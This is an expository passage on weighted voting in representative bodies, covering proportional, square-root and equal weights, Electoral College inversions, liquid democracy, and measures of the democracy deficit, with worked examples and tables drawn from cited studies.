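Someone who opposes the majority on fewer than half of the questions will disagree least often with the representative who opposes it least often. For example, a person who opposes the majority on 30 percent of questions will disagree about 34 percent of the time with a representative who does so on 10 percent, and 42 percent of the time with one who does so on 30 percent. With enough questions, everyone who usually sides with the majority picks the same representative. If these people are more than half of the population, that representative decides every question.

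Cohensius and colleagues call this a dictatorship of the best expert, where the "best" expert is the one who agrees with the majority most often. It isn't always harmful. The table shows how often a random committee would decide against the majority if people's probabilities of opposing the majority were spread evenly between 0 and 66 percent.

| Members | Weighted: the best member decides | Equal votes |
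|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.5% | 25.5% |
| 9 | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| 21 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 51 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

Weighting helps the smaller committees because even a few members are likely to include one who nearly always agrees with the majority. Equal votes are better for the largest committee because independent mistakes cancel out when many members vote, whereas a member who decides alone has no other votes to offset their mistakes.

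The advantage of weighting also depends on having an unusually good member. If each person opposed the majority on 30 to 36 percent of questions, a weighted committee of any size would be wrong on at least 30 percent of them, while a 51-member committee with equal votes would be wrong on only about 0.6 percent.

The weight can even go to the worst member. If more than half of the people oppose the majority on most questions, the representative who opposes it most often is closest to them, as happened with N in the five-person example.

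Cohensius and colleagues then tested weighting on real preferences, using approval ballots from the 2002 French presidential election and rankings of sushi and of university courses. They treated approval of each French candidate as a yes-or-no question. For the rankings, each question was which of two items a person preferred, and each test used 15 such questions.

No dictator emerged. Members who agreed more often with the majority had more weight, but no single member had nearly as much as the theory predicts. Members who often disagreed with the majority did so on different questions, so they didn't attract the same followers. Weighted votes were more accurate than equal votes in every data set, except for very small committees in the French data, and the advantage grew with committee size.

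These results are the best evidence here for weighting on several questions, but the tests favour it in two ways. First, a person's answers about pairs of items are linked, because anyone who prefers tuna to eel and eel to egg must prefer tuna to egg. Agreement on some questions therefore predicts agreement on others better than it would for unrelated policies. Second, the weights came from answers to the same questions the committee then voted on, whereas a real body has to set its weights before it knows all the questions it will vote on.

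### Weights that people change by question

Abramowitz and Mattei tested fixed weights under the opposite condition, where a person's answers to different questions were unrelated. They set every voter's and candidate's answer to each question by a simulated coin toss. They then measured agreement, the share of questions on which the representatives' decision matched the direct vote.

In their main experiment, 301 voters elected 21 representatives from 60 candidates, who then decided 150 questions. The election chose the candidates who agreed most with the voters overall. Every representative started with equal weight, because each voter's single vote was split evenly among all 21. Some of the voters then redirected their votes in one of four ways:

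- to their closest representative, for all questions
- to their three closest representatives, for all questions
- to every representative they approved of, for all questions
- to representatives who agreed with them, separately for each question

The researchers raised the share of voters who redirected their votes from 0 to 100 percent in one-point steps and ran 50 simulations at each step. None of the three fixed methods visibly improved on equal votes at any step. In a second experiment, 100 voters could split their votes among up to 11 of their closest representatives. The researchers tested several election rules, ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, and again found no improvement.

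Changing weights by question did help when enough people took part. There was no visible gain when 10 percent of voters redirected their votes, and the gain was minimal below 20 percent. Agreement with the direct vote rose by about 10 percentage points when 60 percent took part and by almost 20 points at 80 percent. When everyone took part, all decisions matched the direct vote, because every question had at least one representative on the majority's side.

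Fixed weights unsurprisingly fail when answers are random, because a person's closest match among 21 representatives who also answer at random agrees with them on only about 58 percent of 150 questions. Abramowitz and Mattei call their model a toy and warn that its figures are not estimates for real elections. Real opinions have more structure, since someone's view on one tax often predicts their view on another. Cohensius and colleagues' data suggest that fixed weights can help when answers are linked.

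In flexible representative democracy, a system proposed by Abramowitz and Mattei, representatives can publicly commit to their votes before people decide whether to move their own. If someone does nothing, their vote stays split equally among the representatives. The system works like an ordinary legislature when nobody moves their vote and like a direct vote when everyone does.

Weighting can make the result worse if the people who redirect their votes are not typical. Suppose 60 of 100 people and 14 of 21 representatives support a proposal, so it passes when the representatives have equal weights. Now suppose all 40 opponents redirect their votes to representatives who oppose it, and no supporter redirects theirs. The supporters' 60 votes stay evenly split among all 21 representatives, so two thirds of them, or 40, count in favour and 20 count against. The proposal then fails by 60 to 40.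 For it to pass, more than 30 supporters would have to redirect their votes to representatives who favour it.

If the whole minority acts and none of the majority does, the majority is safe only when the number of representatives on its side exceeds

(number of representatives / 2) × (number of people / number of people in the majority)

For 21 representatives and a 60 percent majority, the threshold is 17.5, so at least 18 representatives must side with the majority. Abramowitz and Mattei note that some people would welcome a system in which a passionate minority can defeat an indifferent majority. Such a defeat is still an error by the standard of the direct vote.

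Effort is another obstacle. If 60 percent of people are willing to look up how representatives will vote on each of 150 questions, most of them could probably vote directly with little more trouble. Separate weights for each broad subject would take less effort and would help to the extent that a person's agreement with a representative is steady within a subject.

### Counting the effective number of voices

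Organisers can check how concentrated the weights are before anyone votes. The effective number of voices is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective number of representatives is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For groups A to E, with weights of 45, 25, 12, 10 and 8, it is 100²/2,958, or about 3.4. It would be 5 if the weights were equal and 1 if one representative had all the weight. Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

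If representatives make independent errors of the same typical size, the formula gives the number of equally weighted representatives whose average judgement would be as reliable as the weighted average. By this measure, the five representatives are equivalent to 3.4 equally weighted ones. Proportional weighting is still right for those groups, because their members agree with one another and the representatives make no errors. A low number is therefore a reason to check how well representatives match their groups, not proof that the weights are wrong.

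Concentration of voting power is a particular concern when people choose their own proxies. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites a finding that some delegates amass considerable voting power. It also describes two experiments on liquid democracy, in which people can hand their votes to others. Groups were most likely to reach the correct decision by ordinary majority voting, and much less likely to do so by liquid democracy. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) summarizes theoretical work in which delegation is at least as accurate as direct voting if people choose delegates independently and only mildly prefer more competent ones, because concentration then stays limited.

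The effective number does not always reveal a dictator, a representative who can decide every majority vote alone. If one representative has a weight of 51 and 49 others have a weight of 1 each, the effective number is about 3.8, higher than for groups A to E. Yet the representative with 51 wins every majority vote, while none of A to E can win alone. Organisers should therefore also check whether anyone has more than half of the weight.

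The effective number can also count the same opinion several times. Suppose five of the 21 committee members in the two-group example come from the united group. They split a weight of 984 equally, and the other 16 members have a weight of 1 each. The effective number is about 5.2 and each of the five has less than a fifth of the total weight, but they always vote together and so decide every vote. Adding up the weights of members who nearly always vote the same way before applying the formula reduces the number to 1.03.

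## When a weighted vote still defeats the majority

Even proportional weights can defeat the majority when delegates cast block votes for divided groups. Suppose groups A and B contain 70 percent of the population, and 51 percent of the people in each oppose a proposal that everyone in C, D and E supports. The delegates from A and B vote no, so the proposal fails by 70 to 30. In a direct vote it would pass with 64.3 percent, because its supporters are 49 percent of A and B (34.3 percent of the population) and everyone in the other groups (30 percent).

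Different weights can't solve this problem. The five delegates vote exactly as they did when everyone in A and B was against the proposal, and in that case 70 percent of the people opposed it. Any set of weights produces the same decision in both cases, so that decision must go against the majority in one of them. Equal votes follow the majority here but not in the original example.

Maaser and Napel (2011), in *The Direct Democracy Deficit in Two-tier Voting*, describe the majority deficit, which is the number of people in the majority minus the number who agree with the council's decision. Here it is 64.3 − 35.7, or 28.6 percent of the population. Their own study covers policies that can be placed on a line, where each delegate takes the position of their group's median member.

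Suppose two groups each have members at positions 1, 2 and 9, and a third has members at 8, 9 and 10. The delegates are at 2, 2 and 9, so the council chooses 2, although the median of all nine people is 8. Weighting the delegates' votes by group size changes nothing, because the groups are the same size. If each person instead counted toward the nearest delegate, the one at 9 would stand for five of the nine people and the council would choose 9. The error comes from assigning people to delegates by territory when their neighbours disagree with them.

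### The smallest winning minority

The smallest winning minority is the smallest share of people who can pass a proposal that everyone else opposes. It is just over half of the smallest winning population, because a proposal can pass when just over half of each group on the winning side supports it and nobody else does.

In the example, the smallest winning population is 53 percent with proportional weights, so just over 26.5 percent can win. With equal votes it is 30 percent, so just over 15 percent can win.

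Proportional weights under simple majority rule always keep the figure above 25 percent, because any winning side stands for more than half of the people. It approaches 25 percent when there are many small groups. Miller (2011), in *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College*, gives the formula for k groups of n people each, where both numbers are odd. The smallest winning minority is

(k + 1)/2 × (n + 1)/2 people

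With three groups of three, four of the nine people, or 44.4 percent, can be enough to win a vote. With 101 groups of 1,001 people each, 25.3 percent can be enough.

Even with a higher quota, a proposal can pass without majority support. If it needs delegates who stand for a share q of the people, the support of just over q/2 of the people can be enough. The EU Council's 65 percent population condition therefore guarantees the support of only about 32.5 percent of the people, even if every minister votes as most people in his or her country want. Under the exception for proposals with fewer than four opponents, the figure is 26.6 percent. Only unanimity would guarantee majority support, but it would also let one delegate block a proposal that almost everyone wants.

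### How often the Electoral College inverts

The US Electoral College provides the best evidence on how often inversions happen in practice, because nearly every state casts its electoral votes as a block and records how its people voted. Miller counts inversions in 1876, 1888 and 2000. In 2000, Al Gore won 50.27 percent of the votes cast for the two main candidates, but George W. Bush won the election with 271 electoral votes, one more than he needed.

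The 2016 election added a fourth case, according to Miller's *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective* (2021). Hillary Clinton won 51.1 percent of the two-party vote but lost to Donald Trump. Four of the 49 elections from 1828 to 2020 (8 percent) were inversions, as were 31 percent of the 13 elections with a popular margin of three points or less.

Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, therefore simulated elections that could have happened. In their models, a party's share of the vote in each state is

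state's average + national shock + state's own shock + shocks shared by similar states

The shocks are random. A national shock moves every state together, and some models add shocks that states share because of their region, racial composition or education levels. The researchers estimated the models from elections in three periods, 1836–1852, 1872–1888 and 1988–2016. They then simulated 100,000 elections with each model and counted the inversions.

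About 40 percent of elections with a popular-vote margin within one percentage point were inversions, as were about 30 percent of those within two points. Even a Democrat who wins the popular vote by three points loses the presidency 16 percent of the time in the baseline model for the modern period.

These figures changed little across hundreds of models, including some that left out the years with inversions. Geruso and colleagues' published version (2022) keeps the estimate of about 40 percent. Miller's 2011 paper used a simpler method and put the chance of an inversion at about a half for a near-tie, a quarter at a one-point margin and an eighth at two points. Those figures average roughly 37 percent for margins within one point and 28 percent within two, so the two methods agree well.

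The chance of an inversion is much less certain when we don't know how close an election will be. In Geruso and colleagues' modern models, the probability of a margin below one point ranges from 7 to 23 percent. The risk also differs by party. In the baseline model, a Republican who narrowly loses the popular vote becomes president about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for a Democrat.

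### Uneven weights and block votes

Block votes can cause inversions even when all districts have equal weight, though people often blame the extra weight of small states. In an example from Miller, three districts have three voters each. Candidate R wins two districts by 2 to 1, and candidate D wins the third by 3 to 0. D has five of the nine votes but loses two districts to one.

The 1860 election came close to the extreme case. Abraham Lincoln won 39.8 percent of the popular vote against three opponents. Miller calculates that if a single candidate had received all the opponents' votes, Lincoln would still have won, by 169 electoral votes to 134. He carried most northern states by modest margins, while his opponents took nearly every vote in the South. The inversion came entirely from block votes, since the uneven weights favoured the South and made his victory harder.

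To separate the effect of uneven weights from that of block votes in other elections, Miller recalculated the results with weights exactly proportional to the votes cast in each state. This reverses the 2000 result but not the 2016 one. Uneven weights were therefore decisive in 2000, though that election was so close that many small changes would have reversed it. In 2016, block votes alone were enough to produce the result.

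Proportional weights would also have created a new inversion in 1916, when Woodrow Wilson would have lost despite winning the popular vote. In the 2021 analysis, the total number of inversions is the same with or without proportional weights, although Miller's earlier paper counted 1876 as another that exact weights would correct. The two causes have usually favoured opposite parties, so removing one leaves nothing to offset the other.

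Geruso and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by taking away the two electoral votes that each state has for its senators. In their baseline model, the chance of an inversion when the popular vote was within one point fell only from 43 to 42 percent. The inversions were divided more evenly between the parties, which is fairer to the parties.

A theoretical model shows the effect of block votes on their own. Suppose there are many large groups of equal size and every voter decides by tossing a fair coin. Miller cites simulations by Marc Feix and colleagues in which about 20.5 percent of such elections are inversions. The figure follows from the correlation between the margin among delegates and the margin among people, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Two normally distributed margins with correlation r have opposite signs with probability

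arccos(r)/π

which is about 0.206 here. Coin-toss elections are nearly always very close, so this is not a forecast for real ones.

### When more supporters defeat a proposal

Weighting by population also has a flaw that equal votes don't. Wodak (2024), in *The Perversity of Weighted Voting*, objects that it violates monotonicity and participation. Monotonicity here means that an option should never lose because it gains supporters. Participation means that nobody should get a worse result by voting than by staying home.

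Suppose each delegate's weight is the number of people who voted in their group. In group A, 60 people oppose a proposal and 40 support it, so A's delegate casts 100 votes against. In group B, all 105 people support it. The proposal passes by 105 to 100.

Now ten more supporters turn out in A. Opponents still outnumber supporters there by 60 to 50, so A's delegate casts 110 votes against and the proposal fails by 110 to 105. The ten new voters raised its support among the people from 145 to 155, with the opposition still at 60, but the proposal would have passed if they had stayed at home.

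American history has a much worse example of people adding weight to a vote against their own interests. Until 1865, three fifths of the people enslaved in a state counted toward its share of electoral votes. Enslaved people could not vote, so their numbers gave more power to the voters who kept them enslaved.

Alan Natapoff defended the incentive to stay at home before Wodak objected to it. In 1996 he proposed giving each state electoral votes in proportion to its turnout, while still awarding them all to the state's winner. As Miller explains, supporters of a candidate who was sure to lose a state could then help that candidate by abstaining. Natapoff welcomed this because it would give them some influence, and because the leading candidate would have a reason to offer them concessions to persuade them to vote. But people should not have to abstain to have influence, and those who still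 preferred the other candidate would do better to accept the concessions and abstain anyway.

A better reply is to weight by residents instead of voters. This removes the participation problem, because not voting then has no effect on the weights. The monotonicity problem remains, since ten supporters who move to A still add to its weight at the next population count, but it matters less because few people choose where to live to influence a council vote.

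Another reply is that a delegate decides many questions, so new residents of A may lose on this proposal but gain when A's delegate seeks money for local roads. This is persuasive if people in A share most of their interests, but it is no help to a minority whose interests the delegate regularly opposes.

Equal votes avoid the problem only because the newcomers don't change how many votes a delegate has, whether there are ten or ten thousand. Wodak's objection is a good reason not to tie block votes to turnout, but a weaker reason to prefer equal votes. The objection no longer applies if A's delegate divides the 110 votes 60 to 50, because the proposal then passes by 155 to 60.

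### Splitting a delegation's votes

Proportional weights reproduce the direct vote exactly if every delegation splits its weight in proportion to opinion inside its group. In the five-group example, A casts 22.05 votes for the proposal and 22.95 against, and B casts 12.25 for and 12.75 against. Adding the 30 votes from C, D and E gives the proposal 64.3 votes.

Splitting a representative's vote doesn't replace weighting it. *Are Presidential Inversions Inevitable?* (Cervas and Grofman, 2019) classifies reforms of the Electoral College by whether they change the uneven weights, the block votes or both. The table applies this distinction to two cases. In both cases, C, D and E support the proposal unanimously.

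| Rule | Everyone in A and B opposed | 51% of A and B opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, block votes | passes 3–2 | passes 3–2 |
| Proportional weights, block votes | fails 30–70 | fails 30–70 |
| Equal weights, split votes | passes 3–2 | passes 3.98–1.02 |
| Proportional weights, split votes | fails 30–70 | passes 64.3–35.7 |
| **Direct vote** | **fails 30–70** | **passes 64.3–35.7** |

Only proportional weights with split votes match the direct vote in both cases.

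In the Electoral College, splitting each state's electoral votes between the candidates would help less on its own, because the weights would stay uneven. Miller estimates that in 2016 it would have given Clinton about 272.4 of the 538 electoral votes, just enough to win. She would still have needed about 50.5 percent of the two-party vote to win a majority of electors.

Geruso and colleagues simulated splitting each state's electoral votes, rounded to whole votes. Splitting produced far fewer inversions overall, but not in close elections. A University of Texas at Austin summary of the study (2019) reported that 36 percent of close elections would still be inversions and that Republicans would benefit from 95 percent of those inversions.

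Some of the remaining mismatch comes from rounding, from the extra votes for senators, and from counting residents instead of voters. Geruso and colleagues found that votes cast equaled about 26 percent of the census population in Nevada and 53 percent in Maine. Even with weights exactly proportional to population, a voter in Nevada would therefore have about twice the influence of one in Maine.

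Splitting a group's votes also requires knowing how opinion divides within it. An election provides this information, but a minister in the EU Council seldom knows how people at home divide on a particular regulation. Even without a poll, a delegation's votes will tend to divide much as its people do if voters elect several members by proportional representation and each member votes independently. However, party discipline can make the members vote as a block.

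### Why one group keeps its block vote

A group that splits its votes when the others don't loses influence and gains nothing in return. Suppose instead that all five groups have agreed to split their votes, so the proposal with 64.3 percent support would pass. If A breaks the agreement and casts all 45 of its votes against the proposal, the opposition rises to 57.75 votes and defeats it, as 51 percent of A wanted but most people in the other groups did not.

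Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, proved that this incentive is general. In their model, θᵢ is the margin inside group i, running from −1 if everyone is against to +1 if everyone is in favour. Each group chooses a rule for dividing its weight based on this margin. A block vote uses only the sign of θᵢ, while a proportional split uses θᵢ itself. Each group wants to maximise its members' average benefit, where a member gains one unit if the decision goes their way and loses one if it doesn't.

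Whatever the other groups do, a group that puts more of its weight behind the side most of its members prefer can only make that side more likely to win, so its best choice is to put all of its weight there. But if no group has half of the total weight, there is always another set of rules under which every group does better. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each group's best choice leads to a worse result for all of them.

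Everyone can gain because the block vote doesn't reflect how much each group has at stake. A group split 51 to 49 gains almost nothing on balance from winning, while a unanimous group gains a great deal. If all groups reduce their influence when they are closely divided, each has more influence when its members agree.

A simple proportional split doesn't always give everyone this gain. Kikuchi and Koriyama imagine a union of Florida, New York and Wyoming in which every margin from −1 to +1 is equally likely and the states' opinions are independent. The table shows their results converted into the chance that a voter gets the outcome he or she wants.

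| State | Weight | Block votes | Proportional split | Equal weights, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 29 | 62.5% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| New York | 29 | 62.5% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Wyoming | 3 | 62.5% | 51.7% | 63.5% |

With block votes, any two of the three states can outvote the third, so Wyoming has as much influence as Florida. A proportional split would reduce Wyoming's influence, and a direct vote would reduce it further. All three states gain only under the arrangement in the last column, where they have equal weights and split them. This conflict lessens when there are many groups. Kikuchi and Koriyama calculated that in a model of the 50 states and Washington, DC, all of them do better if everyone uses a proportional split than if everyone uses block votes.

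States' behaviour fits the theory, since all but two give every electoral vote to the statewide winner. In a 2004 referendum, only 34.1 percent of Colorado voters backed switching to a proportional split. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a study by Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens which found that Coloradans would have been worse off if their state had switched alone.

The groups therefore need to switch together. *Exploring Unpopular Presidential Elections* (2012) describes the National Popular Vote plan, under which member states would give all their electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The agreement takes effect only when they have enough electors to decide the election, so no state has to give up its advantage alone. States with 196 of the required 270 electoral votes had adopted it by 2019, according to Geruso and colleagues.

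If the members of such an agreement instead followed the majority among their own voters only, they would merely form a larger block. Kikuchi and Koriyama report a finding by Olivier de Mouzon and colleagues that a regional agreement of this kind lowers total welfare unless about 64 percent of the states join.

### Redrawing groups or voting directly

Redrawing groups to equal size removes the need for unequal weights, but each representative still casts the whole group's vote as a block. British parliamentary districts have roughly equal populations, yet in 1951 Labour won 48.8 percent of the vote and 297 seats, while the Conservatives won 48.0 percent and 302 seats.

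Smaller groups don't necessarily help either. Maine and Nebraska give two electoral votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. If every state had done this in 2016, Miller estimates, Clinton would have had 248 electoral votes instead of 233. But she would have needed about 53 percent of the two-party vote to win, compared with 51.5 percent under the existing system. Miller suggests this is because of extensive Republican gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour a party.

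Redrawing boundaries so that everyone in each group agrees prevents inversions. Inversions are also unlikely if every group closely resembles the whole population, since most groups then have the same majority as the population. They are most likely when one side wins many groups narrowly and loses the others heavily. No map can prevent inversions on every question, because people who agree about taxes may disagree about policing.

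Whoever draws the map can also create that pattern on purpose. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (Aybas, Celebi and Dutt, 2026) gives the example of North Carolina in 2016, where Republicans won 53.3 percent of the vote for the US House and 10 of the 13 seats. The paper studies rules that keep the districts but adjust who wins each seat, so that a party's share of seats comes closer to its share of the statewide vote. Of these rules, only full proportionality ensures that neither party can gain seats from a new map, but it gives some districts a representative from the party that lost there.

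A direct vote removes both causes of inversion. It suits the choice of a president, since voters already cast ballots and there is only one question. For a council that decides hundreds of questions, it would be slow and would require everyone to study each one. Maaser and Napel add that a small body can negotiate compromises that benefit everyone, which a large electorate can't easily do. Such a council would do better with several members from each group, elected proportionally and free to vote differently from one another. If its members insist on block votes, the council can still choose the weights that do the least damage, which needn't be proportional to population.

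## Proportional, square-root or equal weights for block votes

When a delegate for a million people casts a block vote in favour of a proposal, its supporters at home may outnumber its opponents by a few hundred people or by several hundred thousand. The best weight for the vote depends on how large this margin usually is and on the aim, which may be to give people equal influence, to maximise their total benefit or to equalise their benefits.

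### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946, when the design of the United Nations was under discussion, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose looked for weights that would give everyone the same influence whatever the size of their country. A person can change a council's decision only if their vote decides which side their group takes and their delegate's vote then decides the result. If opinions in different groups are unrelated, a person's influence is therefore

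(chance of deciding the group's position) × (delegate's chance of deciding the council's vote)

Penrose assumed that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, as if tossing a coin. In a group of n people, where n is odd, one person's vote then decides the group's position when the other n − 1 people split evenly. In a group of three, the other two split evenly half of the time. In a group of five, 6 of the 16 ways in which the other four can vote are even splits, so the chance is 3/8. For larger groups the chance is close to

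√(2/(πn))

If everyone votes by coin toss, each member's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 125 in a group of 10,000 people and 1 in 1,250 in a group of a million. The second group is 100 times as large, but each member's chance is a tenth as high, not a hundredth. Yes and no votes largely cancel out, so the typical gap between them grows only with the square root of the group's size, and larger groups tend to have closer votes in percentage terms.

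To give members of both groups equal influence, the delegate for a million people must be ten times as likely to decide the council's vote as the delegate for 10,000. In a council with many members, none of them dominant, a delegate's chance of deciding the vote is roughly proportional to the delegate's weight, so the weight should grow with the square root of the group's population. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) recounts Penrose's conclusion that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million.

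On the same assumptions, proportional weights favour people in large groups. A delegate for a million people has 100 times the weight of a delegate for 10,000, which more than makes up for each member's smaller chance of deciding the group's position. The lawyer John Banzhaf used this reasoning in 1968 to argue that the US Electoral College favours voters in large states, even though small states get more electoral votes per person.

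The EU came close to square-root weights without adopting the rule. Kurz and colleagues found that the fixed votes it used until 2014 grew roughly as population to the power 0.48, where 0.5 would be an exact square root. Poland's leaders called for the square-root rule during the negotiations that replaced those votes with the double majority.

### Weighting a delegate by the average majority

Another argument starts from total welfare. Suppose each person gains one unit if the council's decision goes their way and loses one if it doesn't. A delegate's yes vote shows that the group has more supporters than opponents, but not how many more. If the council knows nothing else about the group, its best estimate is the average size of the group's majority,

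average of |supporters − opponents|

The council maximises expected total benefit by adding up these estimates for the delegates on each side and choosing the side with the larger total. Each delegate's weight should therefore equal the average majority in their group. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied this approach in 2006.

If each of a group's n members votes by coin toss, the winners outnumber the losers by an average of √(2n/π). This average majority is about 80 people in a group of 10,000 and 798 in a group of a million. It grows with the square root of the group's size, so this argument also leads to square-root weights. The average majority equals n times one member's chance of deciding the group's position. Coin-tossing voters are on the winning side more than half of the time only because their own vote sometimes decides which side wins, so adding up all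 n members' chances of doing so gives the average majority.

The result changes if members of a group tend to lean the same way. If 55 percent of a group tends to favour one side on each question, though not always the same side, the average margin between the sides is about 10 percent of the group, whatever its size. Weights should then be proportional to group size. The table compares two groups under different assumptions.

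| How people vote | Average majority among 10,000 | Average majority among 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 80 | 798 | 10 |
| Leaning of 50.5 to 49.5 | 117 | 10,000 | 86 |
| Leaning of 55 to 45 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Leaning of 55 to 45 on one question in ten, coin toss on the rest | 172 | 10,718 | 62 |

A leaning of half a percentage point moves the best weights most of the way from square-root to proportional. A larger leaning has a strong effect even if it occurs on only one question in ten, because majorities are much bigger on those questions than on the others.

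For the five groups in the example, the three rules give these shares of the total weight:

| Group | People | Proportional | Square-root | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45% | 31.7% | 20% |
| B | 25 | 25% | 23.6% | 20% |
| C | 12 | 12% | 16.4% | 20% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 14.9% | 20% |
| E | 8 | 8% | 13.4% | 20% |

Suppose A and E vote yes and the others vote no. The proposal passes with 53 percent of the vote under proportional weights but fails with 45.1 percent under square-root weights. If everyone in each group agrees, the square-root result is an inversion. The five delegates can vote in 32 ways. Square-root weights produce inversions in 6 of them, equal votes in 8, and proportional weights in none. The square-root rule is therefore a poor choice for groups whose members agree, such as groups that organisers form by sorting people by their views.

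### When equal benefit requires equal weights

According to Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens, whose analysis Petróczy (2026) summarises in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, square-root weights are best for both total benefit and equal benefit if the interests of people in the same group are unrelated. If people in the same group have identical interests, total benefit requires proportional weights, while equal benefit requires equal weights.

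The five groups show how large this conflict can be. Suppose everyone in a group always agrees, and each group is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. The table shows how often people would get the result they want.

| Weights | People in A | People in B | People in C, D and E | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 93.8% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 73.1% |
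| Square-root | 75.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 71.3% |
| Equal | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

Under proportional weights, group A loses only when all four other groups oppose it. This rule gives the average person the best chance of getting their way, but the 55 people outside A get their way only slightly more often than if a coin toss decided. Equal weights give everyone the same chance, but the average chance is about four percentage points lower than under proportional weights.

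This case for equal weights holds only if people within each group agree almost perfectly and equal benefit matters more than total benefit. If people in a group disagree, a delegate who wins a vote disappoints many people at home, and equal weights no longer equalise individual benefit. The conflict also shrinks as the number of groups grows, according to Kurz and colleagues. They consider it most troubling when there are only two groups and one is 20 times as large as the other, because the larger group then either decides everything or has no more say than the smaller.

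### Policies on a scale

Many decisions are about amounts, such as a tax rate or a budget, rather than a yes or no. In Kurz and colleagues' model of such decisions, each delegate again takes the position of their group's median member, and the council chooses the weighted median of the delegates' positions.

A person has a direct effect on the result if they are the median member of their group and their delegate is at the council's weighted median. In a group of n similar people, each has a 1/n chance of being the median member. If one group is four times as large as another, its delegate must therefore be decisive four times as often to give everyone equal influence, whereas twice as often would be enough in Penrose's model.

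The same requirement follows from considering how much a person's participation changes the result. Suppose a group has n members whose preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a person on one side of the median stays away, the median moves towards the other side by an average of 1/(2(n + 1)). Doubling the size of the group roughly halves this shift.

Large groups have an advantage that partly makes up for this. If everyone's preferences are independent draws from the same distribution, the median of a large group varies less than that of a small one, just as a large survey is more precise. Delegates from large groups are therefore usually near the centre of the council, where the decisive position tends to be, and delegates from small groups are more often outliers. Kurz and colleagues proved that when there are many groups, a delegate's chance of being decisive is proportional to

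weight × f

where f is the probability density of the delegate's position at the overall median. In other words, f measures how likely the delegate is to be very close to the centre.

With independent preferences, f grows with √n, so the delegate of a group four times as large is twice as likely to be near the centre. If that delegate also has twice the weight, they are decisive four times as often as the smaller group's delegate. The right weights are therefore again proportional to √n.

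The agreement with Penrose's rule is partly a coincidence. In Penrose's model, members of a large group have a disadvantage that grows with √n, and their delegate is no more central than any other. In the model with a scale, this disadvantage grows with n, but the delegate's central position offsets part of it. Kurz and colleagues also examined votes with three or more options, but a limited number of them. The two effects then change at different rates, so independent preferences don't generally lead to a square-root rule.

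Simulations had already suggested that square roots work for policies on a scale. In *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems*, Maaser and Napel (2005) tested weights of the form n^α, where n is the number of people represented and α is between 0 and 1. They simulated 10 million decisions for each set of weights, using populations from the EU, the United States and many artificial examples. Values of α near 0.5 gave people the most equal influence in most realistic cases, so they concluded that the square-root rule was more robust than earlier work had suggested. However, this robustness applies only to the type of decision, because all the simulated voters had independent preferences.

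Kurz and colleagues' later analysis shows how much depends on that assumption. They let each group have a common shift in preferences, so that on a given question one group might want higher spending than another. Let σ be the standard deviation of preferences inside a group and τ the standard deviation of the shifts between groups. If both follow normal distributions, the variance of a delegate's position is about

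πσ²/(2n) + τ²

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. Once it is much smaller than τ², delegates from large and small groups are equally likely to be near the centre, so weights must be proportional to population.

Even very small shifts move the best weights toward proportional ones. If τ is 1 percent of σ, the best weights for groups of 10,000 and a million people have a ratio of 1 to 63, compared with 1 to 10 under the square-root rule. For groups of a million and 100 million, the ratio is 1 to 99, which is almost exactly proportional.

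Kurz and colleagues therefore call the assumption of independence "knife-edge". They suggest that the EU could use different weights for different policy areas, instead of recommending one rule for all of them. Square roots might suit competition policy if national differences are small or unstable, and proportional weights might suit agriculture and fisheries, where countries have distinct shares of the land and sea. But even a small lasting difference is enough to favour proportional weights, so few policy areas are likely to qualify for square roots. Another advantage of proportional weights is that Kurz and colleagues' result for them, unlike their result for square roots, also holds when the council requires more than a simple majority.

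### Minimising the democracy deficit

If opinions in different groups are unrelated, the average majorities that maximise total welfare also minimise the democracy deficit, the average squared gap between the popular and council margins. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, give a short proof. When yes and no are equally likely in each group, expanding the square leaves one separate expression for each group,

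w² − 2w × (average majority)

where w is the delegate's weight. This expression is smallest when w equals the average majority.

The table compares the democracy deficit under each rule for the five groups, as a percentage of the average squared margin in a direct vote. Each set of weights is scaled to make the deficit as small as possible. Populations are in thousands.

| How people vote | Proportional | Square-root | Equal |
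|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 41.2% | 36.3% | 43.0% |
| Everyone in a group agrees, and groups are independent | 0% | 7.6% | 32.4% |

Even the best weights leave a large deficit when people vote as if by tossing coins, because a block vote loses much of the information about how the group divided. Wrongly using proportional weights in that case adds about five percentage points to the deficit, and wrongly using square-root weights when members of a group tend to agree adds about eight. The second mistake is far larger when measured in people, because the margin in a direct vote is typically a few hundred people with coin-toss voting and tens of thousands when group members tend to agree.

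Opinions in different groups are often related, since people everywhere may react to the same recession or scandal. Kirsch and Toth (2021) add this relationship to the model in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*. On each question, a group has a leaning T between −1 and 1, and each member votes yes with probability (1 + T)/2. If T is 0.2, for example, about 60 percent vote yes. In one version, T is the sum of a leaning shared by all groups and a leaning specific to that group.

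For large populations, Kirsch and Toth proved that the best weight then has the form

a × (group's share of the population) + b

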